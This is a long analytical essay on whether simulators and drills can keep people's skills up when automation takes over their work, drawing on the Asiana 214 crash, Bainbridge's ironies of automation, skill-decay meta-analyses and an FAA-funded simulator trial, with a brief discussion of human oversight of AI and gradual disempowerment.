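# Can People Keep Their Skills Without Making Real Decisions?

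## What has to be kept up, and what would follow if only real decisions keep it up

Skill maintenance under automation is the problem of keeping people able to do work that a machine normally does for them. It arises wherever someone must take over when the machine fails or reaches its limits, as airline pilots and the operators of chemical and nuclear plants must. As AI systems take over decisions in more lines of work, some researchers propose rules requiring people to stay able to do the work unaided. Whether such rules can work on their own depends on whether simulators and drills are enough to maintain a skill or whether it takes real decisions with real consequences.

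On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall at San Francisco airport. The crash killed three of the 307 people on board and seriously injured 49, according to AeroSafety World's *Safety News* (2014). The pilot at the controls was training to be a 777 captain. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he had 9,684 flight hours and had completed his 777 ground and simulator training by the end of May.

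The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its slide presentation *Operational Factors* gives the sequence of events. The pilot was flying a visual approach without the glideslope, the radio beam that normally guides an aircraft down to the runway. He selected an autopilot mode that started a climb, then countered the climb by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers to idle. This left the autothrottle, which normally holds the airspeed, in a mode where it no longer did. The aircraft sank through the correct path at about 500 feet with its engines still at idle. The instructor beside him called out the speed at 90 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

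Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The crash happened on the trainee's first visual approach without a glideslope outside a simulator, and his simulator practice had not resembled it. In its presentation, the NTSB described him as experienced but lacking critical flying skills. The case illustrates the problem well but is limited evidence about it, because the crash had other causes too. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that the NTSB also pointed to fatigue, and to training that may have left the crew without a full understanding of the automation.

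The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), issued after the investigation, called for Asiana to provide more manual flight "both in training and in line operations" (ordinary scheduled flights). Asiana said in a statement carried by NPR (2014) that it had already implemented this and the board's three other recommendations to it. But the recommendation doesn't settle whether both kinds of practice are necessary. If hand-flying in a simulator is enough to keep up the skill, an airline can leave every scheduled flight to the autopilot. Otherwise, pilots have to practise on some flights that carry passengers.

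### Two kinds of rule

A competence rule is a legal or organisational requirement that people be able to do a task unaided. A participation rule requires people to make some share of the real decisions. A real decision is a choice that takes effect in the world, unlike one made in a drill, a simulator or a test. In a drill, people rehearse a known procedure, and the result has no real consequences. A simulator is a device or program that imitates the working environment and responds to what the trainee does.

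Some practice is hard to classify as either a real decision or a substitute for one. For example, a doctor might write down a diagnosis of an actual patient before looking at the software's answer. This is a parallel decision, which is a person's own judgement on a real case, recorded before they see the machine's. The person's judgement may or may not take effect.

Aviation shows that one of the two kinds of rule can exist without the other. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, notes in a bulletin that pilots must normally revert to manual flight when the automation fails or disconnects, which is close to a competence rule. Yet the same bulletin describes airline policies that range from using full automation at all times except take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. All these pilots must be able to take over, but only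 some get much real practice at it.

Regulators do not think automated flying alone keeps up manual flying skills. The US FAA found an increase in manual handling errors in flight operations data, and warned that continuous use of autoflight systems could degrade a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly. The RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from the aviation safety group for the Americas, cites an airline-industry survey in which a significant number of pilots had experienced a decline in their handling skills. Mohan Ranganathan, a former Boeing instructor, raises the same concern in The New Indian Express's *Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills* (2026).

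For AI, the closest legal equivalent to a competence rule is a requirement for human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the EU's AI Act as requiring that overseers be able to interpret a system's outputs, intervene and override them. This is weaker than a competence rule, because a person can press a stop button without being able to do the job. But knowing when to press it probably takes much of the same skill, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the capacities that oversight needs.

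### What a person has to keep

The classic statement of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge begins by observing that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, yet leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include taking over in an emergency.

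She separated two kinds of skill that a takeover draws on. One is perceptual-motor skill, which covers scanning, handling and controlling, such as holding an aircraft's altitude by hand. When asked to move a process to a new level, an experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output moves there smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. With disuse, operators are most likely to lose the refinements of gain and timing, meaning how hard to push and when. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore be a beginner again when an alarm sounds, a situation that will probably require more skill than usual.

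Cognitive skill is the ability to track a situation, recall steps, diagnose faults and choose what to do. Bainbridge claimed that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop a working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on how well it served them. On the Asiana approach, the pilot made errors in both handling and diagnosis. He did not trim the aircraft (adjust it to relieve the load on the controls) below 170 knots, and he did not understand what the autothrottle was doing. Handling and cognitive skills may fade at different rates, and FAA training material singles out cognitive skills as quick to erode.

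Bainbridge also observed that operators need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone called in suddenly lacks that knowledge, however fresh their skill, so a competence rule that covered only skill would not cover it.

Her first remedy for fading skills was to have operators run the process by hand for part of every shift. If a plant found that idea laughable, she wrote, it had to give them practice on a simulator. She thought a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a high-fidelity one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so simulator training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Operators at one automated plant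 she knew of had found their own solution, which was to switch the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present.

### The argument from competence to participation

If simulators do fail, a competence rule turns out to require much more than its wording suggests:

1. A competence rule requires that people be able to do a task unaided.
2. People who stop practising a task lose the ability to do it.
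3. They can practise on substitutes, such as drills and simulators, or on real decisions.
4. Substitutes do not keep the ability up.
5. So an organisation can comply with the competence rule only by letting its people make real decisions, often enough that the ability does not fade.

If only real decisions keep skills up, then people who must stay able to make certain decisions must actually make them. Few dispute that unused skills fade, though the speed varies a great deal. Nearly all the disagreement is about whether substitutes for real decisions fail to maintain skills.

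There are two ways to resist the conclusion that don't depend on how good simulators are. One is to let the machine stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, so that nobody has to take over quickly. The argument still applies to work that must continue, such as flying an aircraft already in the air. The other way is harder to defend. If the regulator tests people in a simulator, the organisation need only keep up their performance there. The Asiana trainee had completed his simulator course, and the two sides disagree about whether performance in a simulator predicts performance in the world.

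The conclusion may also hold only in part, because a job takes several skills and substitutes may work for some but not others. Suppose simulators preserve a pilot's response to an engine failure but not the pilot's judgement about an approach that is going wrong. The competence rule would then require real practice only for approaches. Substitutes might also slow the loss of a skill without stopping it, so that people needed real decisions less often. The real work required could range from none to a large part of the job, depending on how fast each skill fades and how many people must have it.

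There are three competing views on whether people can keep their skills through substitutes for real decisions. The first is that well-designed simulators and drills, repeated often enough, maintain all the skills people need to take over from a machine. The second is that rehearsal may preserve handling and set procedures, but people keep their judgement only by deciding real cases and learning how they turned out. The third is that training combined with a small share of real work is enough. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) lean towards this third view in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They suggest that a system which allocates work between AI agents and people should perhaps give people some tasks it would otherwise give to a machine, purely to maintain their skills, and accept the minor inefficiency.

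### Why the difference matters for human influence

Airlines care about this because of safety, while others are concerned about human control over society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden AI takeover, as AI slowly displaces people from the economy, culture and the state. They claim that these systems serve human interests tolerably well partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. For example, a state would have much less reason to keep its citizens productive and represented if it lived on taxes from AI profits instead of taxes from its citizens.

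On this account, a society's choice between a competence rule and a participation rule matters a great deal. A bank might let an AI system decide every loan application and have its loan officers practise on old files each month. The officers would keep their skills and the bank would satisfy a competence rule, but none of them would decide a real application. A participation rule would not allow this arrangement, because it would require a person to decide some of the applications.

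The competence rule would still have some value. Staff who can run the bank without the machine can switch it off, and a threat to do so is credible only while they can. But they would hold this influence only in reserve, because the bank would not need them in its daily business. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have kept serving human purposes because they needed people in this way.

If substitutes for real decisions fail to maintain skills, regulators can defend a rule that people keep making some real decisions on ordinary safety grounds, and the rule would also secure some of the human participation that people worried about gradual disempowerment want. If substitutes work, that safety argument is unavailable, and those people have to argue for participation on its own merits, against the objection that it makes decisions slower or worse just to keep humans involved.

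Even the favourable result might deliver less than it seems to. An employer choosing which decisions to leave to people for practice would have good reason to choose ones that hardly matter. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their possible remedies, but they expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get round a limit grows with the value it sacrifices, and countries that don't adopt it may pull ahead economically. The process they fear may also never happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The skills question does not depend on that assumption, since the machine in the Asiana cockpit was an autopilot rather than an advanced AI.

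### Acquiring a skill and keeping it

The argument from competence to participation is about retention, meaning whether people who already have a skill keep it. Many of the studies cited in this debate measure only acquisition, by training beginners in different ways and testing them at the end. A study of retention has to start with people who have reached a known standard, give them different kinds of practice or none, and test them again after a gap. Findings about acquisition do not settle the question of retention, because people might need real cases to build judgement but not to preserve it.

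It is easy to mistake evidence about learning a skill for evidence about keeping it. The Flight Safety Foundation reports a 2012 study in which 60 percent of the participating pilots did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the autoflight system until they had flown the line for about three months. The pilots attributed about 42 percent of their learning of the system to experience on the line. This may be strong evidence that real work teaches the system better than the classroom does, though it rests on the pilots' own estimates. Because the system was new to these pilots, the study leaves open whether a pilot who had mastered it would lose that skill with only simulator sessions to maintain it.

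The Asiana case is ambiguous in the same way. The pilot, who had nearly 10,000 hours, may have lost his feel for hand-flown approaches over years of automated ones, or he may never have acquired it in the 777. The NTSB's statement that he "lacked critical flying skills" is consistent with either explanation.

Bainbridge saw both problems. She feared that the automated plants of her day still relied on the skills of former manual operators, which "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". Tomašev and colleagues point out that junior staff build expertise on the narrow, repetitive tasks that AI agents are most likely to take over first. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish users whose existing skills atrophy from those who never develop the foundations at all. Kulveit and colleagues add an economic reason to expect the second case: once people believe a task will go to machines,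 firms and individuals have less incentive to invest in learning it.

If people need real decisions only to learn a skill, an organisation could give newcomers real cases for their first few years and then maintain their skills in simulators for the rest of their careers. If people need real decisions to keep the skill, everyone who must be able to take over needs a continuing supply of real cases.

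## How fast skills fade when they are not used

Skill decay is the performance people lose over a retention interval, the time between their last practice and a later test. The tasks studied range from golf putting to inserting a breathing tube, so researchers compare losses by converting each one to an effect size (d), the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. If a group loses one standard deviation, its average score falls to a level that about 84 percent of the group beat at the end of training.

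In *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Ackerman (2025) pooled 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, far more than earlier reviews. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use. Speed fell by 0.06, as did measures that mixed speed with accuracy. At these rates, people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, in speed after about 13 months, and in mixed measures after about 11 months.

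These figures cover only skills that involve movement. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation that preceded the article, defines a procedural skill as a learned action with a non-verbal motor component. This excludes reciting the steps of a procedure or answering multiple-choice questions about it. The definition would cover inserting a breathing tube but not deciding whether the patient needs one.

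### From the training gain to what remains

The dissertation shows how a monthly rate turns into a share of skill lost. Take accuracy. Training raised it by 1.49 standard deviations on average. The line that Tatel fitted to the later tests starts with a drop of 0.25 and then falls by 0.08 a month. After six months the loss is 0.25 + (6 × 0.08) = 0.73, which leaves 0.76 of the original 1.49, or about half. After twelve months the loss is 0.25 + (12 × 0.08) = 1.21, which leaves 0.28, or about a fifth. The same calculation for all three kinds of measure gives these shares of the training gain remaining:

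| Months without regular use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 24 | none | 12% | 16% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. More than 80 percent of the mixed results came from medical and dental tasks, where trainees may start with less skill and so have more room to improve.

The straight line cannot be right over its whole length. At 24 months it predicts an accuracy loss of 2.12 standard deviations, which would leave people worse at the task than before they were taught. It also starts with a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation before any time has passed. A likely explanation is that skill fades quickly in the first days and more slowly later. Tatel also tried curves, which fitted the accuracy data better than the line, but rejected them as implausible because they showed skill returning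 at some point without practice.

Wijlens (2019), in *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, found some direct evidence that control skills fade quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. She trained 38 novices at Delft University of Technology to hold an aircraft's roll and pitch steady on a display, then retested them at various points over six months. Wijlens thought that plotting the decline accurately would require more people and gaps in practice of up to several years.

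### How far to trust the averages

Few studies in this literature test skills after long gaps. Of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main analysis, 44 percent were shorter than a week. Only 29 were longer than six months, and 14 of those were longer than a year. The estimate that a fifth of the gain survives twelve months is therefore mostly extrapolated from intervals of days and weeks. Tatel excluded two studies with intervals of five and ten years from the calculation because they would have distorted the slope.

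The length of time without practice explained only about 14 percent of the variation between studies in accuracy and 5 percent in speed. Two groups that had both gone six months without practice could differ greatly, depending on the task, the people and how researchers tested them.

Unpublished studies (theses, conference papers and technical reports) are a further reason for caution, because their monthly accuracy loss was 0.09 standard deviations smaller than in published studies. That difference is about as large as the average monthly loss. But the unpublished studies found larger accuracy losses overall. Tatel concluded that publication bias had probably not affected the results much.

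Other problems would make the true losses larger than the reported ones. In 378 of the 1,352 results in the dissertation, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of these gaps lasted a week or less, but 122 were longer, and people do not normally improve at something by leaving it alone for weeks. Tatel's main explanation is relearning during the test. Suppose a golfer misses the first putt by two feet and then lands the next nine close to the hole. A researcher who reports only the average of the ten will record very little decay. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024)

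 describes a demonstration of the problem. In that experiment, 150 people learned four tasks, including two air traffic control simulations, and returned after a month. The estimate of how much they had lost depended on how the researchers measured and analysed it, especially once relearning had begun.

Unreported practice would also hide decay. A medical student who learns a procedure in January may perform it on a hospital rotation in March, and the researcher who retests the student in June may not know about it.

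Because the errors run in both directions, the averages show only roughly how fast skills fade. Someone who has recently learned a physical procedure will probably lose a good part of it within months, but an airline or a hospital cannot use the averages to predict when a particular employee will fall below standard.

### What slows the loss

People keep skills they use outside the laboratory longer than skills at artificial tasks invented for experiments. Tatel found that accuracy fell by 0.11 standard deviations less per month on real-world tasks, a difference larger than the average monthly loss. About a third of the accuracy results came from laboratory tasks, so the average probably overstates how fast people lose job skills. Speed also declined less on real-world tasks, but that difference could be due to chance. Tatel found no reliable difference in how fast medical, military and sporting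 skills faded.

People also kept their skill at complex tasks better than at simple ones, most clearly on the mixed measures. This may be because complex tasks take more attention and effort to learn. But the real-world tasks were also the more complex ones, so Tatel could not tell whether complexity or being real-world mattered.

The apparent advantage of complex tasks may come partly from how they are tested. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* that a complex task takes longer to test because all its parts need time to play out. A longer test gives people more chance to relearn the skill while researchers are still measuring how much they lost.

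The most useful result for a competence rule is that accuracy fell more slowly among people who occasionally performed the task during the gap. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations a month (plausible range 0.02 to 0.11), which is large compared with the average monthly loss of 0.08. Occasional performance had no detectable effect on how fast people did the task, perhaps because too few studies of speed included people who had kept performing it.

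Tatel's analysis shows that some practice is better than none for accuracy. It counted activities such as earlier retention tests, access to simulators and work placements as occasional performance. Because it did not separate practice on real cases from practice on substitutes, it does not favour either side in the dispute over simulators.

### Do cognitive skills fade faster than motor skills?

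Many writers on automation assume that people keep their handling skills but lose their thinking skills. For statistical support, they usually cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. It analysed 178 results after removing outliers and, unlike Tatel's, included mental tasks. Averaged over all periods without practice, the loss was 0.75 standard deviations for physical tasks and 1.15 for mental ones.

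In their summary, the overall loss rises from 0.01 just after training to 1.4 after more than a year without use. At a loss of 1.4, the average person performs worse than about 92 percent of the group did at the end of training. The article's wording makes it easy to misread this figure as the share of their skill that people keep.

The loss did not rise steadily with time. People tested after one to seven days had lost 1.01 standard deviations, while people tested after one to three months had lost only 0.65. The results table puts the loss after more than a year at 1.27, slightly below the summary's figure, and bases it on only three results. This unevenness matters for the comparison of physical with cognitive tasks, because the analysis did not control for the length of the gap. If researchers tested the two kinds of task at different intervals, part of the difference could come from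 timing.

Experiments on flying support the split more directly. In one by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, reported in 1960 and published in a journal in 1971, people learned instrument flying in a simulator and returned after four months. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of skill retention research for the US research organisation MITRE, describes the training as either five or ten trials. After the gap, both groups had lost more of their skill with procedures than of their ability to control the aircraft, and the loss in control skill was too small to matter operationally. The group with more training performed better throughout.

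Later researchers cite this result. A 2014 report on pilots in automated cockpits, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, described well-learned hand-eye skills as "surprisingly resistant to forgetting" after four months.

Studies of spaceflight tasks found a similar pattern. In a 1972 experiment by Sitterley and Berge, summarised by Gawron, people flew a simulated space vehicle from launch to orbit and handled emergencies. Their continuous control declined only moderately during the first three months, but how well they carried out procedures had dropped sharply after one month and dropped sharply again at four.

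But motor skills can fade too. In a 1967 study by Cotterman and Wood, twelve test pilots became less likely to land a simulated lunar craft successfully as their time without practice increased from four to thirteen weeks. Procedural skills do not always fade. In 1978 Johnson taught people to run a painting process with 83 sequential steps and 24 numerical settings, and found no significant loss after 70 days.

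Tatel reran the 1998 analysis using only motor skills and studies published by that year. Over gaps of up to a week, accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 in the original. Tatel suggests that some of the original studies, such as those in which people memorised nonsense syllables, may explain the difference. This fits the idea that mental material fades faster. Over gaps of more than a year, however, the loss was larger for motor skills, at 2.51 against 1.27 in the original. The 2.51 figure is based on only seven results, so it is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that motor skills hold up well over long periods without practice.

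The categories are also a problem, because Mengelkoch and colleagues compared continuous control with separate steps in a fixed order, not movement with thought. Flipping a switch at the right point in a checklist involves movement, while following a developing situation is continuous mental work. Researchers call tasks with a definite beginning and end closed-looped, and continuous ones open-looped. If continuity explained the flying results, skill at open-looped tasks should fade less everywhere. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite in 1998, with a loss of 1.04 for open-looped tasks and 0.71 for closed-looped ones. Tatel found an advantage for open-looped tasks on mixed measures but not on accuracy.

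The 1998 analysis also classed perception, problem solving and decision making as "cognitive". A pilot's scan of the instruments, which Bainbridge grouped with handling, could count as cognitive too. The category combines recalling a list, noticing that something is wrong and choosing what to do about it.

Over a few months, people who have learned to fly by instruments tend to forget rarely used sequences before they lose the ability to control the aircraft. That is a good reason to worry about emergency checklists, but much weaker evidence that judgement fades faster than handling, because none of these comparisons measured judgement separately.

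### Experienced people after a break

Nearly all the studies behind the averages measured how far people's skill fell from its level at the end of training. A surgeon or captain with twenty years' experience starts from a different level. Gawron cites a 1972 review by Gardlin and Sitterley, which concluded that performance in the final training period was the main predictor of how much people retain. In an experiment on simulated space missions, people who had trained for 60 trials lost twice as much skill as people who had trained for 120. If more practice keeps slowing the loss, experts should lose skill more slowly than the averages imply.

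This protection has limits. In a 1958 experiment on a tracking task, Ammons and colleagues gave some students one hour of practice and others eight. After two years the two groups performed equally well. Eight hours is far less practice than a career provides, so the result does not show how long deep experience lasts.

Direct evidence on experts is thin, and much of it comes from pilots. In 1973, Wilson tested 15 naval aviators on simulated carrier landings. Some were flying regularly, and others had not flown for one or two years. Those who had been away for a year did slightly worse than those still flying, but a second year away made no further difference. Tatel's line for accuracy would have predicted a large loss in the first year and nearly as much again in the second. With so few aviators, Wilson could have missed a real decline, though the result also fits a curve that flattens early.

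Civilian pilots' skills declined for longer. *A Study of the Effect of Time on the Instrument Skill* (Seltzer and McBrayer, 1971) examined seventy private and commercial pilots for the US aviation authority. According to Gawron, the commercial pilots' performance on a check flight kept falling until about five and a half years after certification. Hollister and colleagues found in 1973 that pilots did best on the parts of a flight they practised most, such as take-off, and worst on rare ones, such as recovering from a stall. An expert's overall experience may therefore hide a weakness in a skill that an emergency requires.

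Caines and Danoff's 1967 study of military pilots bears more closely on the argument about real work because it compared pilots who had flying duties with pilots who flew only to maintain their proficiency. The second group had more deficiencies in everything from take-off and navigation to bombing and landing. Performance was weakest on tasks that required pilots to process information quickly while handling the aircraft. Pilots who had flown only for proficiency for two years or more did worse than those who had done so for less time.

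These pilots' skills had fallen behind even though they were still flying. Operational work might maintain something that practice flights do not. But the pilots might equally have flown too few hours, or the services might have given flying duties to their better pilots. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

In medicine, much of the evidence on breaks is opinion. Tatel describes a 2018 study by D'Angelo and colleagues of medical residents returning from research time. Both the residents and their supervisors felt that complex technical skills, including surgical ones, had declined. Braun and colleagues found in 2014 that military physicians returning from deployment lacked confidence in procedures, especially those they had rarely encountered while away. The correlation between exposure and confidence was strong (0.64), but it doesn't show how well the physicians performed.

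People can misjudge how much their own skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that airline pilots tested on manual flying fell short of the level that they and their airlines believed they had maintained. Gillett and colleagues found in 2019 that practising physicians performed better at the skills they used often, with a correlation of 0.60. Frequent use may not fully explain this correlation, because physicians may also seek out procedures they are already good at.

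### How quickly people relearn

People usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Gardlin and Sitterley, in a 1972 review cited by Gawron, reported that people typically regained their old level in fewer than half as many trials as they had first needed. Sitterley and Berge's subjects improved after one warm-up on the space vehicle task and were proficient again after five. Wijlens found that her novices also relearned control skills faster than they had first learned them.

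Pilots whose skills had declined for years could regain them with very little retraining. Seltzer and McBrayer found that commercial pilots regained proficiency with 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. Private pilots needed about twice as long on the ground and two and a half hours in the air.

Fast relearning helps only people who have time for it. Tatel compares riding a bicycle after many years, when a few wobbles do no harm, with giving CPR, when the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives. For a pilot taking over from a failed autopilot, as for someone giving CPR, the relevant measure is performance on the first attempt. A bank whose loan software fails could perhaps hold applications for a few days while its loan officers work through old files to regain their skills. A competence rule could therefore allow a good deal of decay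 in loan officers' skills, as long as they could recover quickly and the bank could wait, but very little in pilots' skills.

For work that allows some warning, the time people need to recover a skill matters more than how much of it they have lost. Losing half the training gain is therefore not, by itself, a reason for constant practice in such work.

### How little is known about judgement

Judgement here means diagnosing what is happening and choosing what to do, especially when no procedure determines the answer. The largest body of data doesn't cover judgement, because Tatel and Ackerman studied only skills with a motor component. The 1998 meta-analysis included decision making but grouped it with memorisation and other mental tasks.

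Casner, Heraldez and Jones gave ten questions from the FAA's written test for private pilots to sixty pilots, who scored 74.8 percent on average. A knowledge test like this doesn't measure how well pilots make decisions, because a pilot can know the rules for flying in cloud and still decide badly about whether to enter it.

The closest experiments use computer simulations in which people set priorities under time pressure. In a 2024 study, Arthur and colleagues trained 81 students for five hours to respond to an explosion on an oil rig. The students directed workers, helicopters and boats to put out fires, rescue survivors and shut off oil valves, sometimes alone and sometimes in teams of three. They returned an average of 73 days later. Team performance fell most when the students' first mission after the break was with their team, and less when each student first did a ten-minute mission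 alone, handling every role.

The 2024 study describes an earlier experiment of the same kind that found very small losses after eight weeks, 0.11 standard deviations for individuals and 0.12 for teams. Tatel's line for motor accuracy would give a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations over the same period. Taken at face value, this suggests that complex decision making can last longer than a physical routine, the opposite of what the split between motor and cognitive skills would predict.

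That comparison is weak evidence because a long mission lets people relearn as they play, and the score combines good choices with skill at operating the controls. The students also had only a few hours of training, so they had no professional judgement to lose. Other simulations have given less reassuring results. For example, Cooke and colleagues found that three-person teams operating a simulated drone lost some of their coordination within ten weeks, although they soon recovered it.

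Bainbridge's point about unused knowledge suggests that judgement would fade in someone who no longer makes decisions. But people can rehearse a decision in their heads more easily than a movement. Arthur and colleagues noted in 1998 that mental practice improves retention more for cognitive tasks than for physical ones, and they left studies that involved it out of their figures. A doctor who still reads about difficult cases and thinks them through might therefore keep more skill than those figures suggest for cognitive tasks.

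Few researchers have tried to measure how fast judgement fades. A search in the 2024 study found 67 papers on skill decay in individuals and three on teams, published from 2012 to mid-2024. The study also found relatively few studies of complex skills since 1998. A proper test would measure experienced decision-makers' judgement on cases with known outcomes, keep them from deciding such cases for months, and measure it again. Employers can rarely spare experts for that long, and experts who stay at work go on using the skill. None of the studies described here ran such a test, so there is no monthly rate of loss for judgement to compare with the 0.08 for accuracy.

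## The case that simulators and drills are enough

Defenders of simulators hold that frequent, varied practice with quick feedback maintains a skill, and that real work provides little such practice. A long-haul pilot may fly for ten hours to make one landing, and may go a whole career without an engine failure. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. On this view, an hour of difficult landings in a simulator should maintain a pilot's skills better than ten hours of cruising and one easy landing, and the lack of passengers should make little difference.

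A simulator removes most of the wait for the situation a person needs to practice. AOPA's *Flying Your Desk* explains that desktop trainers cover a lot in a short time because they put the aircraft directly into the situation the instructor wants. The instructor can also stop the exercise and run it again. In resuscitation training, instructors using rapid-cycle deliberate practice interrupt a scenario to correct a mistake and then restart it, so a team repeats the same steps several times in one session. The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), a set of guidelines on teaching resuscitation, gives this method only weak support because the studies are of very low quality and mostly involve trainees.

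An hour in a simulator may still be worth much less than an hour of the real thing. *Effectiveness of Personal Computers to Meet Recency of Experience Requirements* (Taylor, Talleur and colleagues, 2003) describes an earlier experiment at the University of Illinois in which student pilots learned instrument tasks on a desktop trainer before trying them in an aircraft. Every ten hours at the computer saved them 1.5 hours of flying. Transfer, the degree to which practice in one setting improves performance in another, was lower when the students were reviewing tasks from previous lessons, so simulators may be less useful for maintaining skills than for learning them. At that rate, desktop practice is worthwhile only because it is cheap, with a complete set-up costing less than $7,000 at the time.

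### The Illinois trial

Taylor and colleagues' main experiment is the most direct test of whether simulator practice maintains a skill that people then have to use for real. It tested instrument flying, in which pilots control and navigate the aircraft without being able to see outside. The FAA's recency rule for instrument flying requires pilots to have done certain manoeuvres a set number of times within the past six months. Pilots could already do these in a flight training device, a type of ground trainer, but not on a desktop computer. The FAA paid for the trial, and *Personal Computer Aviation Training Devices* (Talleur, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) is a journal version of it.

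The researchers recruited 106 pilots with instrument ratings. They averaged 50 years of age and 2,460 flight hours, so most were already experienced. All of them met the FAA's currency requirements when the trial began, but 59 had to retrain first because their currency had lapsed for more than a year.

Each pilot began with a proficiency check in a single-engine Beechcraft. An instructor scored two instrument approaches, a holding pattern, steep turns, recovery from unusual attitudes and communication with air traffic control. The researchers then randomly assigned the pilots to four groups. After the first 47 assignments, they also spread the pilots who had passed the check evenly across the groups.

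Three of the groups practised twice over the next six months, for about 1.8 hours each time. One group practised in the aircraft, one in a flight training device and one on a desktop computer with flight controls. The fourth group did not practise. All the pilots agreed to do no other instrument flying during the trial. At the end, they repeated the check in the aircraft with instructors. The researchers tried to keep the instructors from knowing which group each pilot was in.

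| Practice between the checks | Pilots | Passed first check | Passed second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the aircraft | 26 | 11 (42%) | 12 (46%) |
| In a flight training device | 27 | 13 (48%) | 19 (70%) |
| On a desktop computer | 27 | 11 (41%) | 16 (59%) |
| None | 26 | 10 (38%) | 8 (31%) |

Pilots who practised in either kind of simulator passed the second check significantly more often than pilots who did not practise. The differences among the two simulator groups and the aircraft group were small enough to be due to chance. Taylor and colleagues concluded that simulator practice was at least as effective as practice in the aircraft, and they recommended that the FAA let pilots meet the recency rule on a desktop computer.

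The overall pass rates combine retention with improvement, because more than half of the pilots failed the first check. Those who passed it had shown that they had the skill, so their second result measures retention. Of these pilots, 21 of the 24 who practised in a simulator passed again, compared with 7 of the 11 who practised in the aircraft and 6 of the 10 who did not practise. Pilots who used simulators did best, though the numbers are very small. The pilots who failed the first check had something to regain or learn. Of these, 14 of the 30 in the simulator groups passed the second check, compared with 2 of the 16 who did not practise. Much of the benefit of simulator practice was therefore improvement rather than retention.

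### How much the trial can prove

The finding that simulators matched the aircraft is weaker than the finding that they beat no practice. The desktop group's pass rate was 13 percentage points higher than the aircraft group's, but the groups were small. A standard calculation from the published counts shows that the true difference could plausibly be anything from 14 points in favour of the aircraft to 40 points in favour of the desktop.

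The aircraft group had only four more passes than the group that did not practise, a gap that chance could easily produce. The trial therefore did not clearly show that practice in a real aircraft maintains the skill, which makes the aircraft a poor standard for judging simulators. If real flying does keep pilots proficient, either the trial was too small to detect the effect or two sessions in six months were too few.

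The check was unreliable. For a follow-up, *The Effectiveness of a Personal Computer Aviation Training Device*, Taylor, Talleur and colleagues (2005) checked 75 pilots twice within two weeks, with a different instructor the second time. Only 49 percent got the same result both times, about what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because two-thirds of the pilots took their first check in a simulator. In the six-month trial, 70 percent of pilots got the same result twice, so the check was probably measuring something. But an unreliable test tends to obscure real differences between groups. The simulator groups' lead over the group without practice is therefore more impressive, but the check could have missed a difference between simulators and the aircraft.

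Only 42 percent of the pilots passed the first check, even though the FAA's rule treated all of them as current. Taylor and colleagues suggested that some failed because they did not know the Beechcraft, and noted that many had trouble with the approach that uses a glideslope. A regulator that relied on simulator tests would have certified all 59 pilots who had retrained after a long lapse, because they had all passed a check in the flight training device, but only 22 (37 percent) then passed in the aircraft.

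That result is awkward for defenders of simulators, but it doesn't show that simulator training was at fault. Of the 32 pilots who had stayed current in the ordinary way, only 14 (44 percent) passed in the aircraft, which is not much better. Both groups may have done badly because the aircraft was unfamiliar and the check was demanding. Still, passing in a simulator is poor evidence that a pilot will pass in the air, however the pilot acquired the skill.

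The trial covered standard manoeuvres in a light aircraft, and the pilots had a briefing before the first flight. The task most like an emergency was an approach with some of the instruments out of use. The trial supports using simulators to keep up planned instrument procedures for six months, but it does not show how well the pilots would have handled a failure without warning.

### Skills that only drills can keep up

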